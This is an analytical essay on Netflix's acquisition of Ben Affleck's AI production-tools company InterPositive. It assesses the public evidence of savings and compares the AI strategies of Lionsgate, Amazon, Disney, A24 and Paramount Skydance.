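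The count may well come from the productions themselves, because Netflix's rules have required its partners since August 2025 to report any generative AI they intend to use. Those reports would give Netflix a long list of titles but little information about how heavily each one relied on AI. This is a guess, since Netflix has not explained its method. It named only three of the 300 titles and did not give the total number in production, so outsiders cannot work out what share used AI.

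InterPositive could have contributed to only a small part of the 300 titles. The count starts in January, but Netflix didn't announce the purchase until 5 March, 19 weeks before the July letter. To work on every title in those 19 weeks, InterPositive's 16 people would have had to start about three new ones each working day. A film-specific model also needs dailies, so productions couldn't have used one for work done before filming, such as planning shots.

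Netflix did not attribute any of the 300 to InterPositive. It did not mention the company in the letter's passage on generative AI, and Sarandos discussed it on the call only because Sean Diffley, a Morgan Stanley analyst, asked what Netflix had learned from the deal. Sarandos replied that it was "early days" for InterPositive, according to the transcript on an investment site, Statementdog's *Netflix, Inc. (NFLX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He added that Netflix had other generative AI tools, and mentioned its effects unit, Eyeline, and its animation lab. "Early days" is more cautious than "real momentum", though both could be true if a few productions had begun using the tools.

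### Seventeen minutes of a documentary

The three titles Netflix named in July were *Glory*, from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, from Brazil, and *The American Experiment*, a documentary series from the United States. Netflix said they had used generative AI for shots such as bigger crowds, historical battles and wide establishing shots, but did not say which title used it for which shots. Adding people to a crowd resembles a use Affleck described in his 2024 patent filing, where he projected large savings on background actors. A film-specific model is less suited to a historical battle, because there are no dailies of the battle unless the production films a re-enactment.

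Sarandos gave figures for only one of the three, *The American Experiment*. It contains 17 minutes of what he called "AI-enhanced footage", which he said took half the time and half the money of "previous options". Fortune stated this claim as fact in its headline.

Nobody outside Netflix can check Sarandos's claim. He gave no hours or dollar amounts and did not explain what the previous options were, so he might have been comparing the work with conventional effects, a filmed re-enactment or an estimate for either. He also said that AI had let the makers expand the series in ways that were not feasible before. Part of the saving may therefore be hypothetical, as it was for the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*.

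The claim is more modest than the tenfold gain in speed that Sarandos had reported for that building a year earlier, and it probably covers far more footage. But it isn't evidence about InterPositive, because Sarandos credited AI tools in general, even though the question was about the deal. The series was also out by mid-July, so its makers had probably done much of the work before Netflix took over InterPositive in March.

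Halving the cost of 17 minutes saves little by Netflix's standards. If conventional effects would have cost $100,000 a minute, an invented figure, the saving would be $850,000. Netflix would need nearly 140 such series a year to save $117 million annually, the amount that would repay the purchase price in five years without interest.

Diffley had also asked whether savings would reduce Netflix's $20 billion content budget. Sarandos said they would probably go into more films and series. Outsiders therefore can't detect the savings by looking for a drop in content spending. Sarandos expected content expense to rise by about 10% in 2026, up from an average of 8% a year over the previous five years.

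Netflix's profit forecast shows no savings either. The company kept its 2026 operating margin target at 31.5% from January to July, and it tells shareholders that its guidance is its actual internal forecast. Its managers may have expected the tools to make little difference to that year's profit, already allowed for the effect in January, or expected to spend whatever they saved.

### *Animals*

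Affleck's film *Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October, could have been the first public demonstration of the tools. Affleck directed the thriller, about a Los Angeles mayoral candidate whose son is kidnapped, and took the lead role after Matt Damon dropped out. As InterPositive's founder, he had been able to use its software for longer than any other director at Netflix.

At Bloomberg's Screentime conference, nine days before the release of *Animals*, Affleck declined to say where in the film he had used AI. In the remarks The A.V. Club quotes, he doesn't describe any shots or mention InterPositive. The A.V. Club assumed he had used his own company's technology, which is very likely. To explain the technology, it quoted his March statement, which mentions missing shots, background replacement and incorrect lighting, all problems that InterPositive trained its first model to handle.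 Affleck may have used it in the film for all of them or for only one.

Affleck returned to the subject in an interview with Chitwood (2026), *Ben Affleck on the Original Version of Animals, Using AI*, which TheWrap published on the day of the film's release and advertised as covering what he had used AI for. Anything he lists is still the director's own account. Effects companies often publish reels of shots before and after their work once a film is out. A reel for *Animals* would be better evidence, and it would not give away the plot.

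It is also unclear what Affleck meant by "ethical". In the published quotation, he calls the film "a good example" because "it's a very human movie". The words about using AI ethically are in brackets, so a reporter or editor evidently added them for clarity. GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* interprets him as contrasting his approach with typing a prompt and seeing what comes out.

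On either reading, Affleck was talking about the finished film or how much control its director kept. A very human film can still contain images from a model trained on other people's work without permission, or a performance altered by software without the actor's consent. Affleck had addressed training data in March, at least for the footage InterPositive shot itself, but his quoted remarks about *Animals* cover neither issue. He also called AI "another form of computing", the latest in a long series of technical improvements in film and television, which, if right, would mean it needs no special ethics.

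The A.V. Club's objection was about jobs. Its writer, Jarrod Jones, described InterPositive's work as the sort of thing a trained employee might do for pay and benefits. That objection still applies if a director gets everyone's consent and trains only on his own footage. Jones also thought it obvious that Affleck would praise his own use of AI, given the sale and the film he had to promote.

Both articles came out on 1 October, eight days before the film, so they are reactions to Affleck's statements rather than to the film itself. Reviews and viewing figures would not help much in judging the tools, because most people like or dislike a thriller for its story and actors. *Animals* would be a poor test even if Affleck had explained every shot, because he invented the technology, sold it to Netflix and advises the company. He would also have a financial reason to use the tools if any later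 payment to him depends on how widely Netflix uses them, which is possible but not known.

### The team and its managers

InterPositive's position inside Netflix is a little unclear. TheWrap reported in March that the team had joined Eyeline, but in July Sarandos mentioned InterPositive, Eyeline and the animation lab separately and said they were all working together. Perhaps InterPositive has kept its name and its own projects within the larger unit. The arrangement makes sense for production because Eyeline has artists who can try the tools on real shots and fix the failures, but it also makes InterPositive's contribution harder to measure. If an Eyeline artist cleans up a shot with an InterPositive model and two other programs, even Netflix would struggle to tell which of them saved the time.

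In October Netflix announced that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce, and that Peter Rice would replace Bela Bajaria as head of content on 26 October (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*). The head of film, Dan Lin, also left (Stout, 2026, *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*). Both had publicly supported Affleck's business with Netflix, and he lost them within days of the release of *Animals*. Bajaria had appeared with him in the video announcing the purchase, and Lin had welcomed the first-look agreement with Affleck's production company.

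There is no sign that AI caused the cuts. Netflix described them as part of wider "organizational changes", and on the October earnings call Sarandos and Peters linked the new content leadership to weak viewing in the United States. Stout does not mention AI in his account of that month's shareholder letter and call. Many readers of the production technology site he writes for would have wanted to know about a new figure for post-production savings. But his article is short and mostly about the layoffs, so the omission is only weak evidence that Netflix had nothing to report.

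Rice's choice of programmes will affect how much Netflix can use the tools. Stout guesses that Netflix may make more unscripted shows like *The Traitors*. These have few effects shots, and their producers don't relight contestants' faces to match scenes filmed in another month.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would compare productions that used InterPositive's tools with similar productions that did not.

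| Evidence | What would be convincing | Public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reshoots | Extra shooting days on comparable series, with and without the tools | No figures |
| Lower effects costs | Costs for the same shots by both methods, including rejected versions | One ratio from Sarandos, for 17 minutes of a documentary, not linked to InterPositive |
| Wide use | The number of productions that trained a film-specific model and kept its shots | Only the 300 titles, which cover every kind of generative AI |
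| Independent directors | Named directors with no tie to Affleck who identify the shots | No clear case |
| Repeat use | Directors who choose the tools again for their next film | No named case |

Reshoots matter most financially, and Affleck's boldest promise is that the tools can supply a missed shot. Netflix did not mention reshoots in its July letter or in Sarandos's answer about InterPositive. It described a saving on making complicated images, which is mostly effects work.

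David Fincher reportedly used the tools before the sale, but he directed Affleck in *Gone Girl*, so he is not an independent source on them. Danny Boyle may be a better one. According to a GamesRadar+ headline, he admits to using "about 30 seconds" of AI in a forthcoming Netflix film. That is about 0.4% of a two-hour film, and the footage could have been made with InterPositive's tools, Eyeline's or software unrelated to Netflix. Thirty seconds could still be worth a lot to a production if it replaced a day of shooting.

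On the April call, Sarandos named actors and writers who keep coming back to Netflix, and called this repeat business "an ultimate sign that we're doing our job well". A director who finished one film with InterPositive's tools and asked for them on the next would be similar evidence in the tools' favor, and harder to dismiss than interest after a demonstration. It is early to expect many such cases, because by December Netflix had owned the company for nine months, and a film can easily take longer than that to go from the first day of shooting to release.

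Netflix could produce much of the other evidence from its own records without revealing any director's secrets. Its partners have to report their use of AI, and it knows what its productions cost, so it could compare effects spending and extra shooting days across dozens of series. The comparison would need care, because the productions that choose the tools may have the most shots to fix, and so could spend more on effects than the others even if the tools worked well.

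## What the purchase shows about studio strategy on AI

Netflix got its film tools by buying the company that was developing them. Other studios mostly licensed AI, took stakes in suppliers or built tools around other companies' models, and some of their arrangements changed or collapsed within months.

### How other studios obtained AI

Lionsgate made the earliest of these deals in September 2024, when it agreed to let Runway, a developer of AI video models, train a custom model on its film and television library. Neither company announced a price. In *How Lionsgate-Runway Deal Will Transform Both Cinema & AI*, Bordoloi (2024) expected such deals to produce amazing new tools.

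A library is worse training material than dailies for correcting a particular shot. It contains only the takes an editor chose, after effects artists had painted out the wires. Dailies show the same action several times and from several angles, including parts of the set that never reach the screen. But Lionsgate's library, with about 20,000 titles, has far more variety than one production's footage.

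In June 2026 Lionsgate also took an equity stake in Runway (Chitwood, *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*, 2026). The companies planned to develop new stories together and to make short AI-generated series from existing Lionsgate franchises, with the series coming out first. So 21 months after their original deal, the partners were promoting AI-made shows, a different business from correcting footage.

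The stake may also work as a hedge. Anson Funds, an investor pressing Lionsgate to prove it can benefit from AI or sell itself, says the studio's shares fall whenever a new AI video model comes out (Dina, 2026, *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*). If so, owning part of a company that releases such models would offset some of the loss. But Anson has an interest in making the studio look vulnerable, and share prices move for many reasons.

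Amazon built its own tools. In August 2025 it set up an AI Studio inside Amazon MGM Studios under Albert Cheng, a veteran entertainment executive. Interaksyon's *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small team made up mostly of engineers and scientists. Cheng said that the tools would cut costs and that it was essential to keep Amazon's material out of other companies' models.

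By May 2026 the team had a production workspace called Project Nara. It combines other companies' video models with models trained on Amazon MGM's own films and series, and sends each task to the most suitable model, according to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators' Fund*. Nara also tracks where material came from, which helps a studio show that it owns the result. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* reports that Amazon lets only its own studio and the film-makers in a new fund use Nara. Amazon has not disclosed the size of the fund's grants, according to The Decoder.

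In July Amazon began retiring most of its general Nova models, including the video generator Reel, according to a Business Insider report carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate on one new model. It is unclear whether Nara relied on Reel, but a workspace that can switch between models should still work without one of them. Amazon's film work continued. In late October, *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) presented the company's new series as a much bolder step than Netflix's purchase.

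Disney's first large AI deal mainly licensed its characters to OpenAI. In December 2025 The Walt Disney Company announced a three-year agreement that would let fans make short videos of more than 200 characters with OpenAI's Sora. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney would also use OpenAI's software in its own products, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants to buy more shares later. The radio station 92.9 The Wave reported that OpenAI could not train its models on Disney's content.

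On 24 March 2026, 19 days after Netflix announced the InterPositive purchase, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app was six months old, and Disney was to have received warrants instead of cash for the use of its characters, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney and OpenAI had not finalised the agreement, and no money had changed hands. Disney staff working on Sora learned of the closure shortly after a joint meeting with OpenAI, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*.

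404 Media took the collapse as a sign that AI would not be Hollywood's future, and called other studios' efforts underwhelming. That conclusion looks premature, since Lionsgate, Amazon and Disney all expanded their AI plans later in the year. But announcing a partnership is much easier than using it to finish a film, so the sceptics could still prove right about the results.

Disney then hired Karandeep Anand, the former head of the chatbot company Character.AI, as its first company-wide chief technology officer. Character.AI went bankrupt in October, and Disney plans to spend about $180 million over three years to pay and retain 66 people from the company, according to Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*. Disney separately offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

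In November Disney signed a multi-year partnership with Adobe. Adobe's Firefly Foundry service is to provide Disney with models trained on its characters, settings and visual styles (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Disney already uses the service to turn sketches into images for theme-park design. Anand's attempt to standardise AI across Disney has gone less smoothly, because its businesses have their own systems and like them. A person familiar with the company told Cheng that Anand had "made a bunch of enemies" (Cheng, 2026, *Josh D'Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*).

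Unlike Netflix, which bought an AI company, the independent studio A24 received a $75 million investment from Google in June 2026. Google also agreed to develop film-making tools with A24 through DeepMind, its AI laboratory, according to mxdwn Movies' *Google and A24 Form $75 Million Partnership to Develop AI Filmmaking Tools* (2026).

Paramount Skydance, which has been called Skydance since it bought Warner in October, has a less clear AI strategy. In March, Bloomberg listed it with Disney among the studios adopting AI. Cherry (2026), in *What Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking company really shows*, wrote that Skydance's head, David Ellison, had been stressing that it needed to operate fundamentally as a technology company. Neither description identifies a tool, supplier or budget. Skydance has reasons to want cheaper production, since it has promised both a minimum number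 of cinema releases and large savings, but its debt would make a purchase like InterPositive harder to justify.

### Owning a tool or licensing one

Netflix cannot get its $587 million back if the tools work poorly, while a studio that licenses tools can usually stop paying when the contract ends. Spread over five years at a 10% discount rate, the purchase price comes to $155 million a year, excluding staff and computing costs.

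Netflix has not said how many titles use the tools. If it used them on 300 titles a year, the cost would be about $520,000 a title, and if it used them on 50, $3.1 million. A supplier charging less than that for equally good tools would have been cheaper, unless InterPositive's remain useful for much longer than five years. Ownership suits Netflix better than a smaller studio such as A24, which has far fewer productions over which to spread the cost.

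Ownership also gives Netflix more control over unreleased footage, but the gain is limited. Netflix already sends such footage to outside effects companies under contract, and a supplier can install its software on a studio's own computers so that the footage stays in-house. But a contract can't remove a supplier's incentive to use one client's footage to improve a product for its other clients. When the studio owns the supplier, the footage at least stays within one company.

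Amazon promotes Nara's "compounding intelligence", meaning that each production should make the next one faster. Netflix may be tempted to seek the same gain, but it has told film-makers that they get a version of its tool trained on their own production's data. The more Netflix carries over from one film to the next, the less that assurance protects a director who wants to keep her visual style to herself.

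The arrangements also differ in who supplies the underlying models and who can use the result:

| Tool | Source of the underlying models | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| InterPositive's tools, Netflix | Apparently open models that InterPositive trained further | Film-makers working for Netflix |
| Project Nara, Amazon | Other companies and Amazon | Amazon MGM and film-makers in its fund |
| Firefly Foundry models, Disney | Adobe | Disney, though Adobe offers the service to other companies |
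| Custom model, Lionsgate | Runway | Lionsgate, though Runway sells its general models to anyone |

Exclusivity keeps the tools from rivals, but it also means Netflix pays the whole cost of development. Runway and Adobe can spread such costs over thousands of customers and learn from their complaints. Effects firms that work for several studios will also have less reason to master software they can use for only one.

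Ownership protects Netflix best against a supplier discontinuing its product. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on videos for Sora's users, which would equal InterPositive's purchase price in about 39 days. A studio whose workflow depended on Sora would have had to replace it in the middle of a production. Netflix can keep using an open model it has downloaded even if the developer stops supporting it.

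But Netflix could have had that protection without buying a company, since other companies can download open models too. Amazon has reduced the same risk by designing Nara to work with many models.

### Could general models overtake the tools?

In November 2026 Runway added the model LTX Alphagen to its service. It makes mattes, the moving masks that artists create by rotoscoping to separate a performer from the background. InterPositive's background replacement also depends on this separation. Runway calls the mattes "production-grade" in its *Product Updates & Changelog* and offers the model on its paid plans, with output in a format that professional editors use.

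"Production-grade" is the seller's description, and the mask may be inaccurate around loose hair or a blurred arm. Still, Netflix's rivals can now get a version of this function by subscription.

Some of Runway's other new models may be a bigger threat because they can copy the look of reference pictures supplied with a request, without further training. Within a week of Alphagen's release, Runway added one image model that accepts up to 10 reference pictures and another that accepts up to 16. For the missing close-up in the balcony scene, an artist could supply stills of the stuntwoman's glove, the rail and the wall, and ask for a shot of the hand slipping. She would not have to upload the dailies or wait for a film-specific model.

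These are image models, and the close-up needs 48 frames that match each other as well as the surrounding shots. Sixteen stills also contain much less information than hours of footage. But the trend is bad for InterPositive, because the value of a film-specific model depends on how much better it is than a general model with a few good references. As general models improve, that advantage may become too small to justify training a model for each production.

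InterPositive apparently built on open models, which partly protects Netflix against its models becoming outdated. When a better open model appears, Netflix can train it on the soundstage footage. The footage and its labels should remain usable for years, even if each model built with them lasts only months. This approach works only if developers keep publishing good open video models under licences that allow commercial use. The footage will also add less if new models already reproduce the effects of lenses and lighting well.

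Fully AI-generated productions are a more distant risk. InterPositive's tools start from dailies, and a generated series like Amazon's has none. Netflix's software would have fewer uses if studios replaced a large share of their filmed series with generated ones, but one series on Prime Video is very weak evidence that they will.

General models keep improving even when particular products disappear. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, xAI and Google kept working on video after OpenAI dropped it, and OpenAI now plans to return. A studio that licenses its AI tools benefits from this competition if it can switch between them, and Runway now sells access to models from several other developers. Netflix can also switch, because owning InterPositive doesn't stop it from renting tools that work better. If InterPositive's tools became outdated, that would therefore hurt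 Netflix's return on the $587 million more than its ability to make films.

### Why Netflix might have wanted InterPositive

Netflix may have wanted control of a production tool, a team with rare skills, a director whom other film-makers trust, or lower costs. It could easily have had all four motives, but the facts support some better than others.

Since March, Netflix has kept the tools for its own productions and given up whatever it could earn by selling them, which is consistent with wanting control. So are the reasons Greg Peters gave in April for developing AI in-house. FilmTake reports that Netflix liked InterPositive because its software was designed for real productions rather than for general experiments with AI. Sora's closure came after the purchase, so it cannot have been a reason to buy InterPositive, though it made control look wise.

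Netflix had other ways to get control, which weakens this explanation. Its own team had already made AI footage for *El Eternauta*, and Eyeline's artists could test whatever its engineers produced. Amazon had a working production platform, Nara, about nine months after setting up a small team, and it didn't buy a film-tools company. Nara may be worse than InterPositive's software, and Amazon could draw on its cloud business, but Netflix employs thousands of engineers. Wanting control explains why Netflix didn't settle for a licence, but it is less clear why Netflix paid $587 million for it when the tools were still unfinished.

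The team looks more important because the tools were unfinished. All 16 employees moved to Netflix, which would have had little use for the software without the people who understood it. InterPositive's Joe Penna has a background in both film directing and AI, which few people have.

Even so, Disney's recruitment suggests that a team alone should have cost Netflix far less. Disney's $180 million came to $2.7 million for each of the 66 recruits, including three years of pay. Netflix paid $36.7 million per employee, more than 13 times as much, and that excludes pay. The comparison favors Disney because people leaving a bankrupt company have little bargaining power and a chatbot engineer may know nothing about lenses, but those differences would have to justify the entire gap in price.

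Netflix could probably have tried to hire many of InterPositive's staff itself, since they had apparently joined within the previous year, at least one of them from Netflix's own Eyeline. But hiring them would not have given Netflix the patents or the soundstage footage, and the team might have refused to leave Affleck.

Affleck was the only part of InterPositive that Netflix could not have recruited through job applications. Directors cannot easily judge how a model was trained, but they can ask another director whether it harmed his film. Disney's troubles show how badly people can react when an outsider is brought in to standardise AI, although the complaints there came from executives rather than directors. Steven Spielberg, quoted in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), said he was not for AI "if it replaces a creative individual", but saw its value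 in many disciplines. Film-makers who share that view might listen to Affleck.

Other investors also seem to value ties to film-makers. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, has joined Sora's former head in a start-up that plans to train its own video models and win over film-makers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. Google's $75 million deal with A24 also gave it a partner with close ties to directors. Neither example shows that trust leads film-makers to use the tools.

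If Netflix mainly wanted Affleck's reputation, buying his company was an expensive way to get it. Netflix was already making films with him and his production company, and could have hired him as an adviser for a small fraction of $587 million. But his credibility depends partly on having built something, and he might have promoted a rival's software less enthusiastically. By December, no director without ties to him had clearly endorsed the tools in public, so this benefit is still unproven.

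Netflix discusses lower costs less directly than its other motives. In March it presented the purchase as a way to help film-makers. In April it told shareholders that it was giving creators "more and better tools to help them tell their stories", which could make content, its largest area of spending, "even more impactful". Both aims appear in the same sentence of the letter, so it is hard to argue that Netflix hid either one from film-makers or shareholders.

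Cutting costs and getting more impact from the same spending may amount to the same thing, since an effects tool does either only by making each shot cheaper. If a series has $1 million for effects and each shot costs $10,000, it can afford 100 shots. If a tool halves the cost, the producers can make the same 100 shots for $500,000, which saves Netflix money, or 200 shots for the original $1 million, which gives the director a more ambitious series.

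Netflix's executives have consistently described putting savings from AI into more productions. Sarandos said in July that savings would probably go into more films and series, and Amazon's Cheng has said much the same about his own studio, according to Axios. The savings projected in Affleck's patent filing show that the seller, at least, was thinking about cost.

Cheaper shots and control of the tools explain most of what Netflix has said and done, including why it would want a tool that works on dailies, stays in-house and can be used across many productions. Neither explains why Netflix bought InterPositive at this price when it could have built something similar. The more likely reasons for that are Affleck and his team, and the time Netflix expected to save. Netflix has not disclosed enough for outsiders to say how much it paid for each.

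### AI tools in place of a library?

Some commentators thought the timing suggested a change of strategy. Cherry, a media lawyer writing the day after the announcement, contrasted Netflix's "forward-looking" purchase with Paramount's more traditional attempt to grow by buying Warner. FilmTake wrote that Netflix bought a small technology company "instead of pursuing a large studio consolidation". It reported that some analysts thought Netflix might now value production efficiency more than the size of its library, while others saw the purchase as a modest experiment.

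Netflix pursued InterPositive and Warner at the same time, so the AI company was probably not a substitute for the studio. Netflix was reportedly talking to Affleck by the autumn of 2025, and its January forecast allowed for costs from InterPositive while the Warner deal was still pending. It would have owned both companies if Paramount had stopped bidding.

The InterPositive purchase is also too small to be a replacement for the failed Warner deal. Netflix had agreed to pay $72 billion for Warner, more than 120 times the price of InterPositive.

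Netflix says it gave up Warner because of the price. In the April letter it called the studio "a nice accelerant for our strategy, but only at the right price". This fits its behaviour, since it was willing to buy Warner until Paramount outbid it, though a losing bidder has reason to say this whatever it thinks. The higher price could explain Netflix's decision without any change related to AI.

Buying Warner would also have given Netflix the rights to *Harry Potter* and Batman, along with thousands of finished titles that members could watch immediately. InterPositive's tools can improve new films, but they can't provide a library like that.

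Lionsgate's plans support the same conclusion. Its AI-generated series are to use characters and stories it already owns, which gives the studio another use for its library. Anson argues that new video models hurt Lionsgate's shares, which suggests that some investors think AI makes libraries less valuable. But Netflix did not give that as a reason for dropping Warner.

One purchase isn't enough to show that Netflix has changed its strategy. Better evidence would be a series of similar purchases, lower spending on licensed titles, or a refusal to buy a studio at a price Netflix considered fair. Netflix instead planned to increase its content spending by about 10% in 2026 and licensed about 20 shows from Paramount. Its reported bid for Roku would not have settled the question either, since Roku neither owns a large film library nor makes production tools.
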